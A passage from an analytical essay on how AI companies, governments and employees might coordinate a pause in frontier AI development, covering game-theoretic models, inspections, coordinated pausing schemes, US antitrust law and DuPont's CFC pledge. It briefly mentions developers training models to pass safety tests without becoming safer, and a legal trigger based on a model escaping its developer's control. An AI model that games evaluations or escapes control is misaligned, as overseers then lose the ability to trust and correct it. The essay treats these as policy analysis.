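The worried firm could try to pay the confident firm to slow down. But the worried firm expects to gain only 1 from joint pacing, while the confident firm wants about 1.7. Unlike in the bargain with the critic, the disagreement makes this deal harder, because the restraint would start now and the loss from it wouldn't depend on who turned out to be right. If the worried firm put the hazard at 0.30, it would expect to gain 2.5 and could afford the payment, though paying a rival to slow down might breach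 competition law.

A trigger could also help. The confident firm might promise to pace if a test produced a result that would raise its estimate of the hazard from 0.05 to 0.12. Racing would then be worth about 4.5 to the firm, so it would prefer to pace even without a payment.

But the result would have to come early. At a hazard of 0.12, the confident firm would wait at most about five months for safety to catch up. With g at 0.5, each month of racing past the threshold adds a month to the pause needed. If the warning came a year after AI had passed the threshold, the confident firm would still want to race, even if both firms admitted that the worried one had been right about the danger.

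### A pause between two countries

Governments have the same problem, and they usually have less chance to see what the other side is doing. Gan considers a 36-month pause between two countries, one six months behind the other in AI. Both stop improving their systems and continue safety research, but they also keep installing chips.

If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. That is longer than the original six-month lag because much of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that waits a year before cheating starts with four times as much and needs only 8.6 months. After two years it needs 5.7 months, which leaves the leader less than half the original time to notice and respond,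 even though neither country's AI has changed during the wait.

Inspections can deter cheating even if they sometimes miss it. With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above, a country gets 2.5 by complying, 3.2 by cheating successfully and 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time and the race resumes. A 32 percent chance of being caught is therefore just enough to make cheating unattractive. As the time available to catch a cheat shrinks, reaching that 32 percent takes more intensive and expensive monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation (2.5 minus 1.0) and will not spend more than that on inspections. In Gan's example, the cost passes this limit in month 18.9 of the pause, when the time the follower needs to catch up falls below 6.9 months.

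| Assumptions | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

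Matched safety research extends the agreement because it makes a joint pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. The dates deserve little trust because Gan chose the value of control and the price of monitoring for illustration. Gan describes the dates as conditional on those inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. It is more believable that a growing stock of idle chips would weaken a pause, since the chips would help anyone who wanted to break it quickly. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow this.

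In the main example, a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to attack or threaten its rival. If all that mattered was reaching the final level of AI first, the follower would gain little by cheating. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first.

The threat to resume the race also has to be credible. Gan's payoffs use a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the chance is 80 percent in the larger scenario behind the model. At 80 percent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join a race that would probably kill everyone, so the threat doesn't deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation then works only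 until month 10.4. A greater shared danger makes a joint pause more valuable, but it can also remove the threat that deters cheating.

How much a joint pause achieves also depends on whether the first country to reach the most advanced AI is assumed to be able to end the danger from both programs. If it can, a 24-month joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. If the other country's program remains dangerous until it too is finished, the same pause leaves the chance at 79 percent.

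### Self-interest without inspectors

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion with a simpler model. Two states decide whether to race or pause, with no inspectors and no chance to change course later. Racing gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a 15 percent risk of losing control if that state wins, while pausing carries no such risk.

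The result depends on C, which measures how bad losing control would be on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. If two states are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is fairly little uncertainty about the technology, a state that races against a paused rival wins about 82 percent of the time. In this case, by the paper's formulas, both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause if it trusts the other to. Above 8.9 each pauses even if the other races. If one state is well ahead, it may pause out of caution while the other takes the opportunity to race.

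A C of 1.6 is a low threshold for anyone who thinks losing control could mean extinction. But passing it only means that trust between the two states would be enough, and the model doesn't cover where that trust would come from. Gan instead attributes the difficulty to the time and money needed to check on a rival. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range is much like the stag hunt, since either outcome can last once the players expect it.

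Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but founding an institute to test models is a much smaller step than accepting a ban, and none of the evidence measures C. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Roussel and colleagues base their assumed 15 percent risk on surveys of researchers. They too assume that both sides hold the same view of the danger, and leave differing beliefs to future work.

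### Promises that respond to other promises

If two racing companies each promise to stop when the other stops, both can continue for years without breaking their word, because neither condition has been met. To avoid this, the promises have to be able to trigger each other. For example, each company could promise to stop on 1 March if the other has signed the same promise by then.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that, in principle, conditional promises in a two-player game can support any possible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Each player chooses a commitment device that responds to the device the other player has chosen. With suitable devices, this avoids the circularity of two promises that each depend on the other. Players remain free to play without any commitment.

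In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer can guarantee itself 1.0 by racing, so a joint pause worth 2.5 to each is possible. But worse and less equal outcomes are possible too. For example, both developers might pause half the time, while one pauses and the other races the rest of the time. The developer that always pauses would get about 1.6 and the other about 2.9, and both would still do better than in a race. The theorem shows that a deal can exist, but a company that bargains hard could hold out for an exemption.

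It also assumes that the commitment devices work as promised, which rules out defection. Xiong (2018), in the preliminary draft *Commitment Design*, asks where such devices come from. For AI companies, a device could be an escrow agent holding their money, or a cloud provider whose contract lets it cut off computing power during a pause. A company that owned its data centres could ignore the cloud provider.

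False signals are a separate problem, because each company knows more about its own models than its rivals do. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the theory to players with private information. In this setting, conditional promises can achieve only outcomes in which nobody gains by misreporting what they know. If a company could win market share by falsely reporting a dangerous model, no promise that relied on its report would work. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds promises to disclose information only if others make suitable commitments, and shows that in some cases these allow efficient outcomes that unconditional disclosure does not. For instance, a company might open its internal test results to an auditor only if its rival did the same, which would shorten the period of concealment that undermines pacing.

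### One failed test, several paused companies

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that AI developers pause work when a rival's model fails a safety test. Under their scheme, the most advanced models are tested for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The other developers are told of the failure, and they pause work on similar models, restrict access to those already in use, and stop publishing related research. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes only once the models meet a safety threshold.

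This would remove the excuse that rivals are still racing, which helps the critic in the imagined bargain. It also makes a pause more likely for the company, which must now stop when anyone's model fails. Suppose five developers each have a model with an independent 3 percent chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is about 14 percent, so a pause that costs the company 100 would have an expected cost of 14, compared with 3 under its original promise. But much of that 100 may come from losing ground to competitors, who would now be pausing as well. If a shared pause costs the company only 20, the expected cost falls to 2.8, and the company should prefer the joint scheme.

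Alaga and Schuett describe four versions.

| Version | Who runs the tests | What discourages defection | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | Penalties in a contract between developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | A contract with the auditor, who can see the models | The auditor |
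| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator with powers to investigate and fine | The regulator |

Developers can defect most easily when pausing is voluntary, because they can decline to run the tests or publish the results. In a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent agreed that leading developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But agreeing with a survey question doesn't commit anyone to pausing, and public pressure may be weak just when a new model is most profitable. A contract between developers adds a fine. Alaga and Schuett suggest one that rises with revenue, but a company can still choose to pay it. A regulator can do more, but it may be slow to get its powers, and companies may lobby it to use them lightly.

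In every version, a company could technically comply with the rule by arguing that its model isn't "similar" to the one that failed. The proposal leaves the definition of "similar" to further research. That definition matters as much as the danger threshold, because its breadth determines whether the rule would stop one company or the whole industry.

A company that is ahead might trigger a pause with a false alarm to hold its rivals back, while one that is behind might do so to gain time to catch up. Under voluntary pausing, either could falsely announce that its model had failed. An outside auditor makes this harder, though a company that is behind could still train a model to be good at hacking and then submit it. The rules could discourage this by letting the other developers resume as soon as the auditor had cleared their models, while keeping the company whose model failed paused for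 longer. But where companies report on themselves, the same rule would encourage them to hide a real danger to avoid the longer pause. It suits the mutual auditor better, because the auditor runs the tests and doesn't rely on companies to report failures.

A dangerous model could also pass the tests, because developers may train their models to score well without making them safer. Alaga and Schuett therefore recommend keeping some tests secret. They think a mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept. An auditor would also reduce the need for direct negotiation between competitors, which competition law may restrict. Alaga and Schuett admit, however, that companies may be reluctant to give one auditor so much power. They also think governments should eventually require pauses by law.

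A coordinated pause could also end in a sudden jump in capability. If developers keep improving their methods on small models, they may combine all those improvements in a large one as soon as the pause ends, much as idle chips allow a fast breakout in Gan's model. The pause therefore has to cover research into more efficient training as well as large training runs.

### A pledge for employees

Employees could try to slow the AI race even if their companies won't. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted in May 2026, suggests a conditional pledge. Each signer would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for at least K months if at least N employees at every leading AI company signed too. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal leaves N and K open and first calls for a survey of what researchers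 would accept.

This is an assurance contract, a pledge that binds only once enough others have made it. It suits a stag hunt among employees, many of whom may want to stop work but see no point in risking their jobs alone. A website would verify where signers worked and keep their names secret until the pledge took effect. It would publish the number of signers at each company without naming the company. By contrast, the employees' statement of July 2026, which Fortune (2026) covered, committed nobody to stop work.

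The proposal provisionally lists seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring N signers at each company keeps staff at any one of them from stopping while a listed rival continues, but it also lets the least willing company block everyone. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of reaching N, all seven would reach it only 21 percent of the time. Without the two Chinese companies the chance would be 33 percent, but signers might then fear giving China the lead. A commenter estimated that the less cautious developers were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would need at least xAI's staff as well.

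Defection would be easy once the pledge took effect. Signers who stopped work might lose their pay or their jobs, and foreign workers in the United States who lost their jobs might have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. The website could publish the names of people who broke the pledge, but it couldn't force them to stop work. A company could also replace the signers who did stop, move other staff onto their projects or rely more on AI to do the research. The proposal's writer agreed with the commenter that the period in which researchers could have a major impact may be closing.

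Before the pledge takes effect, the public count could be misleadingly high or low. The proposal argues that signatures would carry more weight than an open letter because signers accept a personal sacrifice. But people who expect the condition never to be met can sign without expecting to give anything up, just as a company can promise a pause it is confident it will never have to make. Fear of exposure could also keep sincere people from signing, so a low count wouldn't prove that researchers were content. The proposal admits that every way of checking a work email address carries some risk.

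False signatures would do more damage. A company's managers could encourage loyal staff to sign, wait for researchers at rival companies to walk out, and then keep their own people at work. Checking employment wouldn't prevent this, because the signers would be real employees. A high N would make the scheme harder to arrange quietly, but it would also make the threshold harder for honest signers to reach.

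The proposal would let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, particularly if they left the company. That is fair to them, but everyone could see from the public count when the threshold was near, and a few withdrawals at one company could then stop the whole pledge. Once every company was within a few signatures of N, the website could let only people who had changed jobs withdraw. Signers would have to accept that rule at the start, when few of them would expect it to matter.

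## Who can sign for each camp and what competition law permits

Each person who signs the employees' pledge signs only for themselves. In the imagined bargain, the company's chief executive can sign for the whole company and order its staff to comply, but the critic has no one to give orders to. If the company wants its rivals to pause too, US competition law may forbid the agreement they would need.

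### What each side can offer

A developer controls how it trains its models, when it releases them and which outsiders can inspect them. A critic can offer to support the developer publicly, stay silent, drop a lawsuit or accept a law they dislike.

| Offer | How the other side would notice a breach | Can its maker withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer limits training | Only through inspectors or records of chip use | Yes, by restarting the run |
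| The developer delays a release | At once, though it may still use the model internally | Yes, by releasing the model |
| The developer admits inspectors | The inspectors lose access | Yes, but they keep what they have learned |
| The critic gives public support | At once | Partly, since the company can go on quoting him |
| The critic stays silent | At once if he speaks publicly, perhaps never if he lobbies privately | Yes, at any time |
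| The critic drops a lawsuit | From the court record | Not if he gives up the right to sue again |
| The critic accepts a law | From his public statements, but not from private lobbying | He can change his mind, but the law stays |

The company can reverse everything it offers, but the critic can't revive a lawsuit he has permanently given up or undo a law he helped to pass. If he drops his suit in return for a limit on training, he fulfills his side of the deal on the first day, while the company can abandon its side at any time. It would be safer for him to ask the court to suspend the case, so that he can resume it if the company restarts training. Exchanging his silence for a training limit is also fair, because either side can respond to a breach by withdrawing its own promise.

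Public support is harder to value. A well-known critic's endorsement is valuable to a company because people assume the critic got nothing in return. If the endorsement is part of a bargain, the two sides ought to publish the terms, and it will then persuade fewer people.

### Why nobody can sign for a camp

A trade union can call off a strike because its members joined it, elected its officers and accepted its rules. People who fear AI have no membership list, elected officers or rule that binds a minority. A campaign group can tell its own staff to stop protesting, but its supporters can join another group and carry on protesting. The optimists are no better organised, since OpenAI can't sign for LeCun's company or for start-ups founded later.

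This reduces what the company will concede. In the earlier example, ending the whole campaign was worth 10 to the company, and it expected to lose 3 by making its promise. If the groups that sign account for 60 percent of the pressure on the company, it gains only 6. If newcomers who did not sign then restore half of that lost pressure, the gain falls to 3, which only equals the expected loss, so the company has no reason to sign.

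A group can also gain by refusing to sign. If the trigger occurs, it benefits from the pause like everyone else without having given anything up. Meanwhile, it can recruit supporters who think the groups that signed sold out. Each group may therefore prefer to let the others sign. The company could make its promise conditional on enough groups signing, but any large group could then hold out for better terms.

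A class action settlement can bind people who never signed it. A few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many others, and if a court approves the settlement, it binds everyone in the class who doesn't opt out. But the members need a common legal claim, such as one over a faulty product they all bought, and sharing a forecast doesn't give people such a claim.

### A permanent ban or a conditional pause

People in the worried camp also disagree about what they want. Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divides people concerned with AI safety into those who want to win the race to superintelligence safely and those who oppose the race. The leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did many of their critics. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign a 2025 statement calling for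 a prohibition on superintelligence, and none did.

Commenters on the post pointed out that opponents of the race include people who never want anyone to build superintelligence and people who would allow it once it was safe. One thought the difference didn't matter yet, because both groups want the same thing now and a later government could lift any ban. Another observed that the campaign groups ControlAI, PauseAI and Stop AI all oppose racing but differ on what should follow a moratorium.

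That alliance can last while everyone demands an immediate halt. A conditional bargain strains it, because its terms must cover what happens if the trigger never occurs and when a pause ends. Suppose both factions give the trigger a 30 percent chance. Someone who wants a conditional pause values the pause at 100, while someone who wants a permanent ban values it at only 20, since development continues before the pause and can resume after it. A 30 percent chance of a pause is therefore worth a concession of up to 30 to the first and up to 6 to the second. If the company insists on a concession worth 10, only the first will sign.

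The second faction has allies in Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence. Someone who considers the work a serious crime would find it hard to promise a company to stay silent while the work continues.

Vague wording has helped to keep the coalition together. Tegmark defends the 2025 statement's lack of legal definitions by arguing that experts and legislators can supply them once there is political will for a ban. A commenter who appears to work at OpenAI refused to sign partly because nobody agrees on what "superintelligence" means. Unlike an open letter, a trigger needs a definition, so the camp would have to face its internal disagreements before anyone could sign for it.

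### Organisations, governments and legislatures

The simplest substitute for a camp is a named organisation, which can sign a contract, hold money that a court could seize, and discipline its staff. A company would want to sign with the few groups that cause it the most trouble, and to pay only for the pressure those groups can stop.

A government can speak for more people. At the White House in September 2026, the technology companies that signed the voluntary accord agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control they also accepted: internal controls on their models, internal teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The government that received these promises doesn't share the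 worried camp's forecast. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

A legislature can bind people who never agreed, including rivals and companies founded later. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress that would turn something like an if-then commitment into law. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. There would have to be a foreseeable risk that the model would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's control.

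The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A critic who accepted it would therefore give up rules that exist or soon will in exchange for a power that the government might never use. Tam notes in *United States*, a summary of the law in late 2026, that California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. At that time, no federal proposal had become law. Whether this is a good exchange depends partly on how likely the critic thinks a federal judge is to act in time.

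### What the Sherman Act forbids

Developers that want to pause together without a new law have to consider the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890 to stop businesses from combining against their customers. Section 1 outlaws every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Read literally, that would cover almost any contract, because a company that promises its output to one buyer can't sell it to another. The Supreme Court therefore applies the section only to unreasonable restraints.

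Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Once a court puts an agreement in this group, it doesn't ask whether customers were worse off or whether the companies meant well. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the good an agreement does for competition against the harm.

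The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement among AI companies to train their next models a year later as an output restriction. When oil companies agree to pump less, their customers pay more. Under the AI agreement, subscribers would pay the same price but wait longer for a better model. The firm says a safety reason would probably not save the agreement if the court considered it a bare restraint on production. It adds that the form of the agreement matters. A joint promise to slow down looks much worse than a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

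The companies could reply that they would be holding back a dangerous product, whereas the oil companies hold back a useful one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with the type of arrangement, or when an industry's product can't exist without some agreement among competitors. Sports leagues are the usual example of such an industry, since teams must agree on the rules before they can play each other.

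Even under the rule of reason, a pause agreed between AI companies might be unlawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would therefore have to argue that their pause improved competition, perhaps by producing models that customers could trust. Their real reason for pausing, to prevent a catastrophe, might not be accepted as a defence.

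### Alone, together or through an auditor

Felstead applies these rules to the four versions of coordinated pausing, the scheme in which one company's failed safety test also pauses its rivals.

| Arrangement | Is there an agreement between rivals? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | No | Low |
| The companies sign a joint pause | Yes | High, and a court may well find it illegal per se |
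| Each company signs with the same auditor | Arguably, since one company's failure stops the others | Uncertain, with some chance of the rule of reason |
| A law requires the pause | No | None under antitrust law |

A company that pauses alone is protected because it has not agreed with its rivals to pause. If rivals see it pause and then slow down too, each for its own reasons, that is also generally lawful.

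The shared auditor is the hardest case. Each company contracts only with the auditor, but promises to stop when a rival's model fails. Felstead thinks this could work much like a joint restriction on output. An independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies an argument for being judged under the rule of reason, because they would make it harder for the companies to use a pause for their own advantage. This legally doubtful design is also one that Alaga and Schuett rated highly.

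A promise that depends on a rival's promise, such as "We will stop if you stop", makes a pause more attractive because it links one company's decision to another's. That link also makes the promise look like an agreement. An offer can be risky even if nobody accepts it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, has brought cases against companies that merely invited a rival to raise prices.

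In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing by its own decision, but the other project would presumably have to agree to the assistance. The two steps together might then amount to an illegal agreement to restrict output. Whether they would is uncertain, because the charter leaves the details to later agreements.

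### The dispute over pacing

These questions became practical on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to pace development together. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors.

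Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and said that anyone at a leading AI company with a concern would get a meeting. But Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that, five days after the essay, nobody had asked for one. Woodward also said the administration was considering updating its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks to cover new threats from AI.

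By 7 October the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). They had reason to go beyond Amodei's narrow waiver, which would protect conversations but not a pause that the companies agreed on in them. Senators had also tried to add an AI exemption to a defence bill, according to a September report, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but Congress does not appear to have enacted one.

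On 18 September four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on the day of Amodei's essay, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly backed Amodei that day.

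The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down alone for safety, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). They also claim that the coordination began months earlier, and cite the statement that AI company employees signed in July. If a court accepted the statement as evidence of coordination, employees who signed a public letter could create legal trouble for their employers.

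The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving that an agreement exists. Altman wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", which may only mean that he shared Amodei's opinion. His clearest promise that day was to give independent evaluators employee-level access, which doesn't restrict what OpenAI sells. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also followed security incidents, so it had a reason to slow down that was unrelated to its rivals.

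But OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If the companies discussed release dates or training speed, those talks could help the plaintiffs more than any public post. As of late November, no ruling in the case appears to have been reported.

### Whether companies need an exemption

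An analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, cites several current and former officials who doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws can already deal with dangerous or defective products and that AI is not exempt from them. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

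Experience suggests that competing AI companies can do some safety work together under existing competition law. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models without any special exemption. Under a 1993 US law, courts must also judge many joint research projects by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their project can limit the damages they might owe.

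The officials also have reason to be suspicious. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it. For instance, five leading companies might agree on a test too expensive for any start-up to run. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) even call the request for an exemption a ruse.

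On the other side, Felstead accepts that courts would probably uphold most joint safety work, but thinks that legal uncertainty alone can deter it. Private plaintiffs can normally claim triple their actual losses. Suppose a company expects to gain $10 million from a joint testing project, but sees a 5 percent chance that customers will win a claim for losses of $120 million. With triple damages, its expected liability is $18 million, so it drops the project even though it would probably win in court. If the 1993 law limited the award to actual losses, the expected liability would be $6 million and the project could go ahead.

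The government has also made the law harder to interpret. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They began work on a replacement in 2026 but do not appear to have published one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an exchange among antitrust experts from 17 November, found that most opposed an exemption but many wanted guidance. One said industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Chamber quotes only a handful of replies and doesn't name the experts, so the exchange is a rough guide to professional opinion.

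New guidance would help less with a pause than with testing. The old guidelines generally presumed a collaboration lawful if its members held no more than 20 percent of the market or, for research, if at least three independent efforts could replace it. A pause is most useful when every leading developer joins, which would leave few or no independent competitors at the frontier. Guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs, although a court may find it persuasive.

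The two sides are partly talking about different things. Kanter and Woodward offer reassurance about working together on safety, but neither has said that competitors may agree to slow down. The 1993 law doesn't clearly help either, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that are transparent, limited in time, open to review and tied to narrowly defined safety triggers. An if-then commitment between developers could meet those conditions if it had an end date and an outside reviewer.

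Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a proposed arrangement, and the department will state in a letter how it expects to respond. A group of developers could submit a draft contract with a shared auditor and learn the department's view before anyone paused. The letter wouldn't stop a private lawsuit. But antitrust law is a weak excuse for the lack of a joint pause if the company citing it never asks for such a review.

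### A promise to a critic or a government

A single developer's promise to a critic carries much less legal risk than an agreement between rival developers. The developer and the critic don't compete, and the developer could lawfully pause on its own. A contract that lets the critic enforce the pause doesn't make it an agreement between rivals. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators likewise doesn't require competitors to coordinate, as Holland & Knight notes.

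The antitrust risk returns if the critic is also a competitor. Musk has warned about AI for years and has sued OpenAI, but he also owns a rival developer, so a promise to him to slow down would be a promise to a competitor. The risk also returns if the critic acts as a go-between. If a critic collected the same promise from five companies and assured each that the others had signed, a court might see one agreement among the five, much as it might with a shared auditor. It would be safer for the critic to negotiate with each company separately and make each promise depend only on that company's own test results, but this would remove the assurance that rivals will stop too.

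Companies that make a promise to a government are best protected from competition law when the government makes the promise compulsory, and less protected when it is voluntary, even if officials encouraged it. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and said that approval from federal officials would not have given them immunity without authority from Congress. The White House accord covers controls and audits, not the speed of development, so it raises few competition problems as written. But if the signatories used their regular meetings to agree on release dates, the president's invitation would give them little protection.

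The Supreme Court does, however, generally protect companies that jointly petition the government, even for a law that would reduce competition. The critic in the imagined bargain could therefore ask the company, and then each of its rivals, to support a bill requiring every leading developer to pause when the trigger occurred. The companies could lawfully campaign for the bill together, but they could not lawfully promise one another to follow its terms before it passed.

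## What happened in earlier technologies

At least one company has asked for binding limits on both itself and its rivals. In 1986 DuPont, the American chemical company that made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), publicly supported an international treaty to limit them. It had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if the evidence showed they were harmful, which makes it the closest historical match to the company in the imagined bargain. Scientists have also held back research on several occasions, usually with no company on the other side.

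### DuPont's pledge

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that the chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont doubted this and offered a promise in return for time to study it. The company helped pay for research and asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results, according to Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) in *There's Money in the Air*.

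DuPont made the promise in two versions. In a New York Times advertisement of 30 June 1975, which the advocacy paper *Du Pont* quotes, the company said it was "prepared to stop production" if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard. In testimony to Congress, which Smith (1998) quotes, it said it "will stop production" if credible data showed that people could not use CFCs without a threat to health. Neither version specified how much ozone loss would count, who would judge the evidence or how soon production would end.

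Nobody accepted the offer. Critics kept campaigning, the makers of some well-known sprays dropped CFCs, and the US government banned most aerosol uses in 1978. European governments mostly didn't follow, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market. DuPont therefore had good reason to insist later that any new limits apply to its foreign rivals too.

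When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped set up a trade association to resist them. The National Academy of Sciences then cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 10–15 percent to 2–4 percent, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. A company that thought it might have to keep its promise would have wanted substitutes ready, so DuPont either thought the trigger very unlikely or did not take the promise seriously.

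British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. The next year, two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. DuPont announced that it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" and supported a treaty. It wanted to hold production at existing levels, while EPA officials called for an immediate cut of 85 percent.

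The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set a 50 percent cut by about the end of the century. It was partly an assurance contract between states. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, it would take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

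On 22 February 1988, three US senators asked DuPont to honour its pledge. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the pledge stood, but that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". By then, aircraft measurements had linked chlorine to the Antarctic ozone hole. In mid-March, an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent over the Northern Hemisphere. On 24 March, Heckert wrote to the senators again and promised a complete phase-out of CFCs. He gave no date for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

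### Evidence, substitutes and the treaty

DuPont said the evidence had changed its mind, and the timing supports this. One of its managers told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The panel's findings were also new to policymakers. Hoffman and Wells explain in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons* that the treaty's negotiators had not taken early signs of global ozone loss into account. But a DuPont scientist sat on the panel, and Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had in effect made its choice in 1986 and that the panel's report only brought the date forward.

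Whether DuPont already had substitutes is disputed. In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), the historian Ted Parson says that the crucial advances all came after governments agreed to the 50 percent cut, and that the threat of regulation drove the research. In 1979 DuPont described the alternatives as possible in principle but expensive and ten years away, and most people concluded that they were hopeless. DuPont said the same in 1986, having done no more research, and this time people concluded that a few years' work would be enough.

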